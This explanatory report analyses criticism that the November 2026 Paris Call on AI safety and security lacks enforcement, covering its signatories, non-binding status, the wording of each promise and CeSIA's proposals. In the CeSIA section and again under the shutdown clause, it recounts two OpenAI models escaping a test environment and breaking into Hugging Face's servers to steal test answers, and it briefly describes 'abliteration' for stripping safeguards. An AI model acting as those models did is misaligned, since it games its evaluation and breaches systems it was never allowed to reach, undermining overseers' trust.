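# Criticism that the November 2026 Paris Call on AI safety and security lacks enforcement

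## What is the Paris Call, and who signed it?

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an international declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI models. A group of governments and AI companies agreed to it on 9 November 2026 at the Élysée Palace in Paris. They promised to develop common ways of testing these models, hold developers accountable for them and share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no penalties for signatories that break these promises, and by the next day a French safety group, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), had criticised the text for lacking effective enforcement.

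The Dutch government published the November 2026 Paris Call under the name "Paris Declaration". Two other documents have similar names. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in 2018 (the 2018 cyberspace call). On 2 December 2026, his office issued the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders*, which is about European competitiveness in technology.

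### The meeting of 9 November

Macron held the meeting on a Monday, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had announced a gathering of AI practitioners, researchers and industrialists, but the guests also included heads of government.

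The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) gives the fullest account of who attended. It lists the leaders of eight states besides France: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, as did representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The leaders of seven AI companies attended, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning who now works on AI safety, took part along with other researchers and people from civil society. The Élysée described the meeting as a continuation of one at Évian on 17 June between G7 leaders and the heads of AI laboratories.

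Little of what the participants said to one another is public. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026) briefly reports the speech by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who joined online. She said that cutting-edge AI brings new security problems, including its use in cyberattacks and "loss of control", where people can no longer direct or stop a system. She argued that governments have to cooperate because the effects cross borders. Japan also wants to host an AI summit soon.

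Macron summed up the result on X. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he said participants had committed to better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and holding developers accountable. His original French post said these commitments came "de tous" (from everyone). If he meant everyone at the meeting, that is an overstatement, because Bessent attended and the United States did not sign.

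### What the declaration contains

The official English text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), went online at 20:35 that evening. It has three strands:

- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and published results.
- Everyone in the AI industry bears responsibility according to their role, and developers of frontier models in particular are to disclose known risks, support outside testing where appropriate and be able to shut their models down.
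- Signatories will share information about serious incidents and work on systems for early warning.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualified last year may no longer qualify, and the declaration uses the term without defining it. Which companies count as frontier developers affects who has promised what. Anthropic and OpenAI plainly develop frontier models. Hugging Face, another signatory, is best known for hosting models that other people have built, and Synthesia sells software for making videos with artificial presenters. Both have signed the whole text, but the second strand's promises for "developers of frontier models" will require much less of them than of OpenAI, if they require anything.

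The Paris Call credits earlier efforts with laying the groundwork. These include the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 countries drew up a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It also mentions the Évian meeting and a session of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments were also voluntary, so the Paris Call continues an approach that governments and companies had followed for three years.

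### Who signed

The lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, with a note that the statement was open to new endorsements and the page was "being updated". Two press reports of 10 November, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) and Josh Scott's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), give the same totals for governments and companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also published on 10 November, listed nine governments and nine companies.

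| | Canadian list, 9 November 2026 | Dutch list, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

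The Dutch list has the later date, which would normally be reason enough to use its count. The three extra governments could have signed overnight, but according to the Dutch page, all nine signed on Monday 9 November. The two press reports don't help date the change, because both came out several hours after the Dutch page and still gave the lower number. The reporters were probably working from what officials had published the evening before.

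Another possible explanation is that a Dutch official mistook a list of participants for a list of signatories. The nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight states whose leaders attended, according to the Élysée. The companies do not fit this explanation, however. The Dutch list includes Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, which the Élysée does not count among the seven companies at the meeting, and omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that did attend.

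Japan is the most doubtful case. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November for Sumikai, a German news site about Japan, that Takaichi had called for better regulation of AI but had not signed the closing document. The Jiji Press account doesn't mention a signature either, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence. However, the Government of the Netherlands, itself a signatory, lists Japan by name. The Dutch page is the only evidence that the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone signed, but no report like Ziegler's contradicts it in their case.

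Six governments and nine companies appear on both official lists of signatories. Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and Sakana AI each appear on only one, so it is unclear whether they signed. Small discrepancies like this follow many summits, but this one bears on the criticism that the Call lacks enforcement, because nobody can hold a government to a promise without knowing whether the government made it.

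The governments' copies of the text also differ. In the Élysée and Dutch government versions, the signatories call for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's site leaves out verification, probably because Canada posted a slightly earlier draft. Of the four items, verification is the closest to enforcement, because it means checking that a party has done what it promised.

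The four civil society groups on the Canadian list are Bengio's research organisation LawZero, the French non-profit SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. None of them regulates AI or develops frontier models for sale, so others would have to carry out most of the promises in the text.

### Who did not sign

Stanciuc and Josh Scott both say that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed as of 10 November. A member of the US cabinet took part in the discussion, whereas the Élysée's account of the meeting mentions nobody from China, Google or Meta.

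The absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta leaves large gaps, because the two countries lead the development of AI and the two companies are among the leading developers. No Chinese AI company is on either list. Several of the most important corporate signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are American, so they have made promises in Paris that their own government has not joined. The signatory governments can regulate what these companies do in their territory, but the US government has the most direct authority over the companies' laboratories and head offices. Josh Scott doubted how effective the commitments could be without wider support, especially from the United States and China.

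The absences also affect the companies that did sign. If Anthropic or OpenAI were to delay a model for outside testing, Google would be under no matching promise to wait. Keeping the promise would then put the signatory at a disadvantage, and the greater the disadvantage, the more tempted it would be to interpret the promise loosely.

### Voluntary, non-binding and unenforced

The criticism of the Paris Call turns on three ideas that public debate often runs together.

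A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or state chooses to make and can drop without a legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. The law may still require some of the promised conduct. For example, if a company promises to report serious incidents and then hides one, it faces no penalty for breaking the promise, but it can face one under any country's statute that requires the report.

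The Paris Call is a non-binding declaration, an international text that states intentions but creates no duties under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, and a state that has joined one must perform it in good faith. The Paris Call has few of the usual features of a treaty. It has no clauses on ratification, when it takes effect or how a party may withdraw, and company executives signed it alongside heads of government. The text repeatedly uses forms of the verb "commit", and officials speak of signatories, which can make it sound like a treaty, but in a non-binding declaration these words express political resolve rather than legal obligation.

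Enforcing a promise requires someone to check whether it is being kept, someone with authority to judge whether a lapse amounts to a breach, and a consequence for a breach. With a speed limit, a camera measures the car's speed, a court decides if the driver disputes the charge, and a guilty driver pays a fine. Without the camera, nobody would know who was speeding. A dispute between the driver and the police would go unsettled if there were no court, and a driver who admitted to speeding could keep doing it if there were no fine.

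The Paris Call is non-binding, but that does not by itself show that it lacks enforcement. A voluntary scheme can be enforced, as when a trade association audits its members every year and expels those that fail, while some legally binding treaties provide for neither inspections nor penalties. Enforcement depends on whether someone checks compliance, judges violations and imposes consequences.

The developers promised to have mechanisms that can shut a model down. To check this, someone outside the company would have to test the mechanism, or at least see the records of a test. Someone would also have to decide whether, say, a shutdown that takes six hours is good enough, and the declaration gives no figure. A developer that broke the promise might be fined, lose a government contract, or be removed from the list of signatories, and the last two would not need a treaty. Bad publicity is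 possible in any case, but it depends on someone checking and finding the breach. On 10 November, Josh Scott wrote that it was not yet clear how the commitments would be enforced.

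## Who says the Paris Call lacks teeth, and what do they want instead?

News outlets published three criticisms on 10 November, the day after the meeting, including Josh Scott's doubt about enforcement. The critics objected to different things, and only CeSIA has published a detailed programme of its own.

### The criticisms of 10 November

CeSIA's objection became public through an article by Stanciuc on the technology news site The Next Web. According to the headline, a safety group says the Call "lacks teeth". The phrase has no quotation marks in the headline, so it may be a journalist's summary rather than CeSIA's wording. A line beneath adds that there are "no shared risk limits", without attributing this to CeSIA.

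A shared risk limit would be a level of danger, the same for every developer, at which a company has to stop or add safeguards. The Paris Call could have made such limits part of its commitments without setting any penalty for crossing them, so the lack of shared limits is a separate complaint from the lack of enforcement.

*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (Global News, 2026) also uses the word "teeth", in quotation marks that may mean someone said it in an interview or may only be for effect. The article's summary includes a harsher remark, whose speaker it doesn't name, that anyone who wonders whether voluntary standards work in the AI industry should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". After a mass shooting in that British Columbia town in February 2026, OpenAI faced criticism for not having alerted the police about the attacker's use of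 ChatGPT. The remark is about the industry's voluntary standards in general. The shooting happened nine months before the Paris Call, so it doesn't show that the Call failed, but it is a reason to distrust similar promises.

Josh Scott, writing for the Canadian technology site BetaKit, was milder. He wrote that it is "not yet clear" how anyone will enforce the commitments, which leaves open the possibility that the signatories will find a way. He also described the Call as the sort of measure the Canadian machine-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had been asking for. But in the earlier BetaKit story he links to, the two joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, which the Paris Call does not create.

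### CeSIA's position before the Paris Call

CeSIA's earlier publications are the best guide to what it probably meant. The group does research, training and policy work in Paris, and takes part in the kind of international meeting that produced the Call. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) lists it as a contributor to INTAiC, a platform for pooling evidence about AI and cybersecurity. Microsoft and AI Safety Connect, which both signed the Call, also contribute. CeSIA was therefore criticising a text that some of its partners had endorsed. Those partners may well agree with CeSIA about the weaknesses, since an organisation can sign a weak text in the hope of strengthening it later.

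CeSIA also started and coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. According to a CeSIA hiring notice from spring 2026, the signatories include 12 Nobel laureates and 11 former heads of state. The group's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, counts ten former heads of state and more than 200 signatories in total (*CV Segerie 2026*).

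The red lines call asked governments to reach an agreement, with robust means of enforcing it, by the end of 2026. The Paris Call came out about seven weeks before that deadline and set no red lines. In February 2026, Segerie had already convened a workshop on red lines in New Delhi with officials from several countries, including Canada, which later signed the Paris Call.

That workshop took place alongside an international AI summit in New Delhi, to which more than 80 countries sent delegations, and CeSIA was scathing about the summit's final declaration. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), a newsletter from the following week, CeSIA complained that under each of the declaration's seven themes, called "chakras", the drafters had specified that any initiatives would be voluntary and have no legal force. It counted 15 uses of the word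 "voluntary". Counting words is a crude test, though, because the Paris Call uses "commit" repeatedly and is no more binding than the New Delhi declaration.

In the newsletter's better argument, CeSIA asked why governments had produced such a weak text when three AI company leaders had, within a few days of one another, spoken in favour of international oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a global treaty on powerful models was possible, with enforcement mechanisms and China's signature. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted at least a minimum of shared standards. CeSIA put part of the blame on the Trump administration, which had rejected global governance of AI outright, but said other countries could go ahead without the United States.

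In November some of them did, and the result was again voluntary. Altman and Amodei took part in the meeting, and both their companies signed. Their remarks in February make it harder to argue that the companies would never have accepted anything stronger, though an executive risks very little by praising a treaty that nobody has drafted.

### What CeSIA wants in place of voluntary texts

In its hiring notice, CeSIA said that it wanted to build, within 18 months, the capacity "to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones". The plan has four parts:

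- technically precise risk thresholds, so that an evaluator can tell whether a model has reached one
- evaluation that does not depend on the companies' goodwill
- disclosure that the law requires
- international coordination, so that no company has to choose between caution and survival

The Paris Call deals with the last three subjects in some form. Its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", disclosure of known risks and the sharing of information about incidents. The main difference is that CeSIA's plan would give the developer no say in whether outside testing is appropriate. The Call doesn't specify who judges this, so in practice the developer probably will.

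CeSIA has a recent reason to distrust such promises. Its *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* reported that Anthropic had just abandoned its long-standing flagship commitment not to train or deploy a model before showing that its safety measures were sufficient.

The hiring notice also compares AI with banking before the 2008 crisis. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that new financial products had become too complex for even their creators to understand. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the premise "slightly Luddite". Three years later, major banks collapsed. CeSIA blames the way supervision worked. Banks used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed, and under a voluntary programme supervisors could examine the books but not order changes. Rating agencies took fees from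 the firms whose products they rated.

Rajan's foresight is weak evidence about AI, because many warnings about new technology have not come true and it is easy to pick out one that did. The account of the supervisors is more useful because it describes checks that made little difference. The Paris Call will have the same fault if it leads to outside testing but the testers can't make a developer change anything.

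In July, CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts") compared AI safety with aviation safety. The European safety standard for large aeroplanes runs to 1,389 pages. It requires any single failure that could bring down the aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, or less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency verifies that manufacturers comply, and its own pilots take part in the test flights. AI developers, by contrast, assess their own models against levels of "acceptable risk" that they have chosen themselves.

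A regulator could copy aviation's use of independent inspectors now, but would need another way to set risk thresholds. Engineers can use tests and decades of flights to estimate how often an aircraft part will fail. Nobody can yet put a comparable figure on the chance that a new model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

CeSIA's further claim, that AI incidents now happen daily because of the lack of independent evaluation, is harder to accept. Its main example is a pair of OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the tests they were taking. (Both companies signed the Paris Call a few months later.) But this happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations, so mandatory outside testing before release could have come too late to prevent it. Inspectors would also have needed access to OpenAI's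 own testing.

At the international level, CeSIA proposes an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspection missions. CeSIA admits that nuclear plants and data centres are very different, but thinks some of the tools for oversight and verification would carry over. It also worked on the red lines in a model treaty on advanced AI, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in 2026 after working with more than 25 specialists. The red lines would prohibit autonomous cyberweapons, help with developing weapons of mass destruction, and the circumvention of human control. CeSIA added that defining prohibitions is not enough without an "architecture to enforce" them.

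Besides a binding text on AI, CeSIA wants existing law enforced. On 9 July it wrote to the President of the European Commission, together with six European organisations, Bengio and other researchers, and Brando Benifei, one of the two lawmakers who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. They urged the Commission to enforce the Act diligently once its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. When the Commission postponed the deadlines for other parts of the Act, CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* called the delay a dangerous precedent that might encourage more requests to loosen the law.

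CeSIA says the public is on its side. In an OpinionWay poll it commissioned, 42% of French people wanted to pause AI development or slow it significantly, and 8% wanted to accelerate it. But people can want slower development without having a view on treaties or inspectors. CeSIA's analysis of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance is more relevant. Binding measures had more support than voluntary ones, even among submissions from industry. People who write to a UN consultation are hardly typical, and CeSIA has an interest in the answer, but it has published every submission and the quotations behind its figures, so others can check the count.

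### The campaign for a treaty to stop the race

Pause IA, a French campaign group, wants something more drastic, an international treaty that would stop the AI race. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reported on 6 November that the group had called a march for 14 November to demand one. The planned route led from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, and neither country's government went on to sign the Paris Call. The plan predates the Call by at least three days, so the march was not a response to it.

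CeSIA and Pause IA both want binding international rules, but the same rules might not satisfy both. CeSIA argues that aviation developed thanks to its safety standards, and it presents strict rules as compatible with continued innovation. Pause IA wants the AI race itself to stop. In the version of the Paris Call that the Dutch government published, the signatories instead begin by affirming their "shared interest" in building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Inspectors and fines would make the text enforceable, but the signatories would still be agreeing to keep building advanced AI.

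### Five claims in one phrase

The complaint that the Call has "no teeth" can mean at least five things, only some of which would require legislation to fix.

| Claim | What would answer it | Could a voluntary scheme provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text does not bind | A treaty, or national laws that impose the same duties | No |
| It sets no common limits | Risk thresholds or red lines that apply to every developer | Yes, if the developers agree on them |
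| Nobody checks | Evaluators whom the developers do not control, with access to models and records | Yes, if the developers let them in |
| Nothing follows a breach | Fines, lost contracts or removal from the list of signatories | In part: removal from the list, but not fines set by law |
| Key actors are absent | Signatures from the United States, China, Google and Meta | Yes, if they choose to join |

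Critics of the Call have not stressed all five equally. The Tumbler Ridge remark is an attack on voluntary standards, so it belongs with the claim that the text is not binding. The line in The Next Web about risk limits concerns the content of the promises. "Teeth", strictly speaking, refers to consequences. Scott asked about enforcement, which covers both checking and consequences, and also raised the absence of the United States and China.

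Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. The AI Act is binding law, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for providers of general-purpose models that breach it, but CeSIA complains that it still lets developers set their own thresholds and doesn't require independent evaluation. The IAEA, CeSIA's preferred model, is stronger on checking than on punishment. If its inspectors find that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards obligations, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't impose a fine.

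The claim about absent actors differs from the other criticisms because even severe penalties in the Paris Call would have had no effect on Google or China, which did not sign it. Their absence matters more because the signatories declared, in the text that the Government of the Netherlands published, that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks".

Demands for stronger enforcement can also conflict with demands for more signatories. Each inspection or penalty added to the text would have given a hesitant government or company another reason not to sign, and the United States did not sign even a version without penalties. A critic who wants both may have to choose which to pursue first. In February, CeSIA advised other countries to go ahead without the United States, which suggests that it would choose enforcement.

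## What does the text oblige a signatory to do?

The Paris Call creates no legal duties, and its promises vary in strength. Developers promised unconditionally to disclose the known risks of their models, but they can decide when outside testing is appropriate. The signatories did little more than recognise the value of incident reporting. The most demanding clause concerns "strict compliance" with safety standards, and how much it requires depends on whether a government has set any.

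### Why the promises are not legally binding

The Call does not use the words "voluntary" or "non-binding", but that does not make it a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is preparing guidance on non-binding international agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented the first five draft conclusions as chair of its drafting committee. Under the drafts, if an agreement contains no statement on whether it is binding, readers must weigh all the evidence of whether the participants intended to bind themselves. Some committee members added that readers should not infer this intention merely because a disclaimer is missing.

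In *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2025) collected the signs that courts and governments use to judge whether a text is legally binding. According to the Baltic states, non-binding texts typically lack clauses on applicable law, settling disputes and registration with the UN. The Call has none of these clauses. Portugal uses "will" and "decide" in non-binding texts instead of "shall" and "agree". The Call never uses "shall", but it uses "agree" once, where the signatories "agree to publish" some of their evaluation findings. That one verb is weak evidence that the Call is a treaty, because the Élysée issued it as a press release and the Government of the Netherlands labelled it a "diplomatic statement".

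A text can bind states whatever its label. As Forteau recounts, the International Court of Justice treated the minutes of a 1990 meeting as a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain. But many of the Paris signatories' promises are to work on something or explore it, and governments don't usually write that way when they mean to bind themselves. Restating the Hiroshima and Seoul promises doesn't give the Call legal force either. The tribunal in the South China Sea arbitration rejected a similar argument from China, holding that political aspirations do not become binding just because states repeat them in several documents.

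OpenAI could not have become a party to a treaty, even if the text had used "shall" throughout, because only states and international organisations such as the UN can make one. Governments that want a treaty to affect companies promise one another to pass laws that the companies must then obey. A government can also sign a contract with a company, but the Call would be an unusual contract because the signatories chose no governing law or court and most of the terms are too vague for a judge to apply. Fife's committee left private bodies out of its guidance.

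Fife pointed out that a non-binding text can still have binding effects under a participant's own national law, and some committee members noted that it can help to interpret a treaty. Those effects would come from the law or treaty, so a government that wanted to use the Call in this way would have to find a suitable one.

### How firm is each promise?

The full text from the Government of the Netherlands contains promises by developers, by "policy makers" (in practice, governments), and by all signatories together. The table lists the main ones roughly from firmest to weakest.

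| Subject | Who promises | Key words | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No recipient, date or level of detail |
| Shutting models down | Developers | "commit to implement" mechanisms | Only operations within the developer's control |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Only for concerns about systemic risks |
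| Safety standards | All | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Evaluation findings | All | "agree to publish" | Only non-sensitive findings |
| Common evaluation framework | All | "are committed to establishing" | No date |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | "support" | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Company governance | Developers | "are committed to working on" | No result required |
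| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No law promised |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | No action required |
| Incident reporting | All | "recognize the value" | A cooperation mechanism is only something to explore |

The developers' clearest promise is to disclose risks, but the text doesn't specify whether they must inform the public, a regulator or their customers. They could disclose a risk months after releasing the model and still claim to have kept their word. The promise also covers only "known" risks. A developer that tests its models less will know of fewer risks and have less to disclose, so on its own the clause slightly discourages testing.

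The shutdown promise also covers models in training and internal use. This is useful because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers did so during internal testing. However, the clause lists "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a developer might argue that the ability to restrict a model is enough. The clause also requires developers to have a mechanism without specifying when they must use it.

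The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of a model that other people run on their own computers. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some such limit was unavoidable, because nobody can switch off every copy. Developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The drafters could also have asked them to take extra care before publishing the weights. The text names one method of removing safeguards, "abliteration", which alters a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

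Governments made their firmest promise to whistleblowers. They committed to offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". An email address would be enough to provide the channel, but protecting an employee from dismissal normally takes a law. A government without such a law would probably have to pass one to keep this promise.

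The promise on outside testing is much weaker than the one on disclosure, though both are in the same sentence. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last phrase gives companies the most latitude, because a developer that currently gives outsiders a few days with a finished model could simply continue doing so. The subheading of Stanciuc's article, according to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft "promise shutdown switches and outside testing", is accurate about shutdown switches but overstates the commitment to outside testing.

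The signatories also agreed to publish their findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. Only "non-sensitive" findings have to go in. Some exception is reasonable, because a full account of how a model helped to design a weapon could help the next person who tries. But nobody other than the evaluator has a stated role in deciding what is sensitive, so an evaluator could easily withhold an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

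Developers recognise the importance "that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management, monitoring of new capabilities, red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and reporting lines that protect researchers. "Must" is the strongest verb in the declaration, but it oddly appears in a clause where developers only recognise that something is important. They then commit to "working on" a governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight, which a company could do for years without finishing one.

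The section on incidents opens firmly, with all sides "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Macron's statement that participants had committed to better sharing of alerts is a reasonable summary of that line. The details are weaker. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet decided that they need a mechanism or what it would cover.

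### Strict compliance with whose standards?

One clause comes much closer to enforcement than the rest. The signatories promise to comply strictly, throughout a model's life, with rigorous safety standards that a country's competent authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The promise is not qualified by "where appropriate". The clause meets two parts of the three-part test of enforcement, because it provides for checking by outsiders and puts an authority in charge that could judge a breach. It sets no consequence for a breach, but a national authority may be able to impose one under its own law.

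It also seems to contradict the promise on outside testing, in which developers kept the qualifier "appropriate". The two clauses are consistent if third-party evaluation is required for checking compliance with an official standard and optional otherwise. But a developer would have good reason to argue that the later clause, which deals specifically with developers, governs all outside testing, and the text provides no way to settle the dispute.

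What the clause requires depends on each country's standards. If a country has none for frontier models, a developer there has nothing to comply with and the authorities have nothing to oversee. If the standards are already part of a binding law, the developer had to follow them before it signed. The promise adds most where a government has recognised a voluntary technical standard, because a signatory has then publicly committed to follow it strictly and let outsiders check. A government could therefore give the Call some force with fairly little effort, by recognising a good standard and publicly holding signatories to their promise.

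Some of the governments concerned were still at an early stage of work on standards in November. On 13 October, Britain and Canada announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) that they would focus on "collaborating on technical standards" and exploring coordinated evaluations. On the day of the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out how Britain "would look to advance work on international AI standards", according to the British Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). That statement doesn't mention signing the declaration, so it doesn't settle whether the UK was a signatory. The Call lists common technical standards among the things that "would" support the future evaluation framework. Some countries may already have usable standards, because governments often keep developing standards after the first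 ones are in force. But a promise of strict compliance means less if the signatories are still working out which standards it covers.

It is also unclear which country's authorities count. OpenAI offers its models in most of the signatory countries. Its promise could refer to authorities in the United States, whose government did not sign, or to those in every country where it does business. The second reading would give a small signatory such as Norway a say over OpenAI, at least for what it offers in Norway. The word "national" is also a problem, because the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, is not a national authority. France, Finland and the Netherlands could answer that they recognise EU rules, which is probably what the drafters intended.

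The clause uses "we", so governments are making the promise too. Companies keep it by following the standard, and governments can "ensure" compliance only by making companies do so. Read literally, the clause commits signatory governments to enforce their own standards. Critics who want more than a voluntary text could usefully quote it to ministers.

### What is missing?

Stanciuc writes that "there are no shared risk limits", and the full text supports this. The signatories say they are most concerned about misuse, including in cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, and about loss of control, but they set no level at which any of these dangers becomes unacceptable. The common framework might later include risk thresholds, but the text mentions only technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies. A developer could measure a danger by an agreed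 method, publish the result and release the model regardless of the result.

The signatories also set no deadlines for the framework, the repository or the whistleblower channels, and scheduled no follow-up meeting to review progress, although they speak of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results". A government that has done nothing after two years can therefore say that it is still working on these measures.

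Nobody has the job of checking whether signatories keep their promises. "Verification" appears once, in the introduction of the Dutch and French versions, and no later clause gives anyone the task. The text does mention the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which governments cooperate on testing, but its role is to help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions. That would help an inspector, but it is different from inspecting companies. Under the strict compliance clause, national authorities check compliance with their own standards, but not with the rest of the Call.

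Anyone who believes a signatory has broken a promise has nowhere to complain. The whistleblower channels come closest, but they are for concerns about systemic risks, and a broken promise to support outside testing might not qualify. Each government would also run its own channel, so officials in different countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

The text also sets no consequence for a breach, not even removal from the list of signatories. It does allow for "clear incentives" for companies to put safety first, but that sounds more like rewards than penalties. Governments also recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Such laws could make companies more careful, but they would normally apply after the damage, and one of the clause's stated aims is "legal certainty" for AI companies.

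### An example: a dangerous finding before release

A developer that signed the Call might test a new model three weeks before its planned release and discover that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks. This finding would fall within the Call's priorities, since the common framework is to focus on dangerous misuse "including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

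The company now knows of the capability, so it has to disclose it, but it may choose when and to whom. It could comply by sending a detailed confidential warning to a government's cybersecurity agency, which would give officials and software makers time to repair the flaws. Arguably, it could also comply with one sentence in the documents that accompany the release: "The model shows advanced cyber capabilities." Attackers would learn roughly as much from that sentence as defenders would.

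The company would struggle to argue that independent evaluation of such a model is disproportionate to the risk. It could still say that the evaluation must fit its existing practices, and give the outside testers only two days. If they advised against release, the company would not have to follow their advice, because it promised only to support the evaluation.

Under the strict compliance clause, the company would have to check whether a competent national authority has set or recognised a standard for models with cyber capabilities. If the standard requires developers, for example, to block requests for attacks and have an outsider confirm that the block works, the company has promised to do both under that authority's oversight, and may have to delay the release. If no authority has a relevant standard, the company has no obligations under the clause.

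The company must have a way to shut the model down even while only its own staff are using it, but it doesn't have to shut it down. It also doesn't have to keep the weights private. If it publishes them, other people can remove the safeguards and run copies that the company cannot stop, and it has promised only to acknowledge that risk.

The finding might not count as an incident, because nobody has attacked anything yet, but the phrase "material precursor signals of serious harm" seems to cover it. However, the signatories only recognised the value of sharing such signals, so the company could keep the finding from governments and rival developers until release without breaking this part of the Call. It could probably also withhold the test results from the public repository, on the reasonable ground that they are sensitive.

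In a country without a relevant standard, two companies could therefore respond very differently to the same discovery and both claim to have kept every promise in the Paris Call. One might delay the release for three months, warn the makers of the affected software and give a government institute full access to the model. The other might release the model on schedule, after a two-day evaluation and with one sentence of disclosure.

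A third company might release the model without disclosing the capability. That would be a clear breach, since disclosure of known risks is one of the few promises with no qualification. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of the breach until someone used the model in an attack or another tester found the same capability. An employee could report it earlier through a government whistleblower channel, if one existed, but the text doesn't specify what officials should do with the report.

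## What does the Tumbler Ridge case show about voluntary standards?

Global News summed up the doubts about voluntary standards with a remark about the families in Tumbler Ridge. The remark goes back to June 2025, when OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over messages about gun violence and did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people. The case is good evidence that a company may set a poor safety rule when nobody else has a say in it, but weaker evidence about the Paris Call, which deals mainly with other dangers.

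### From the flag to the shooting

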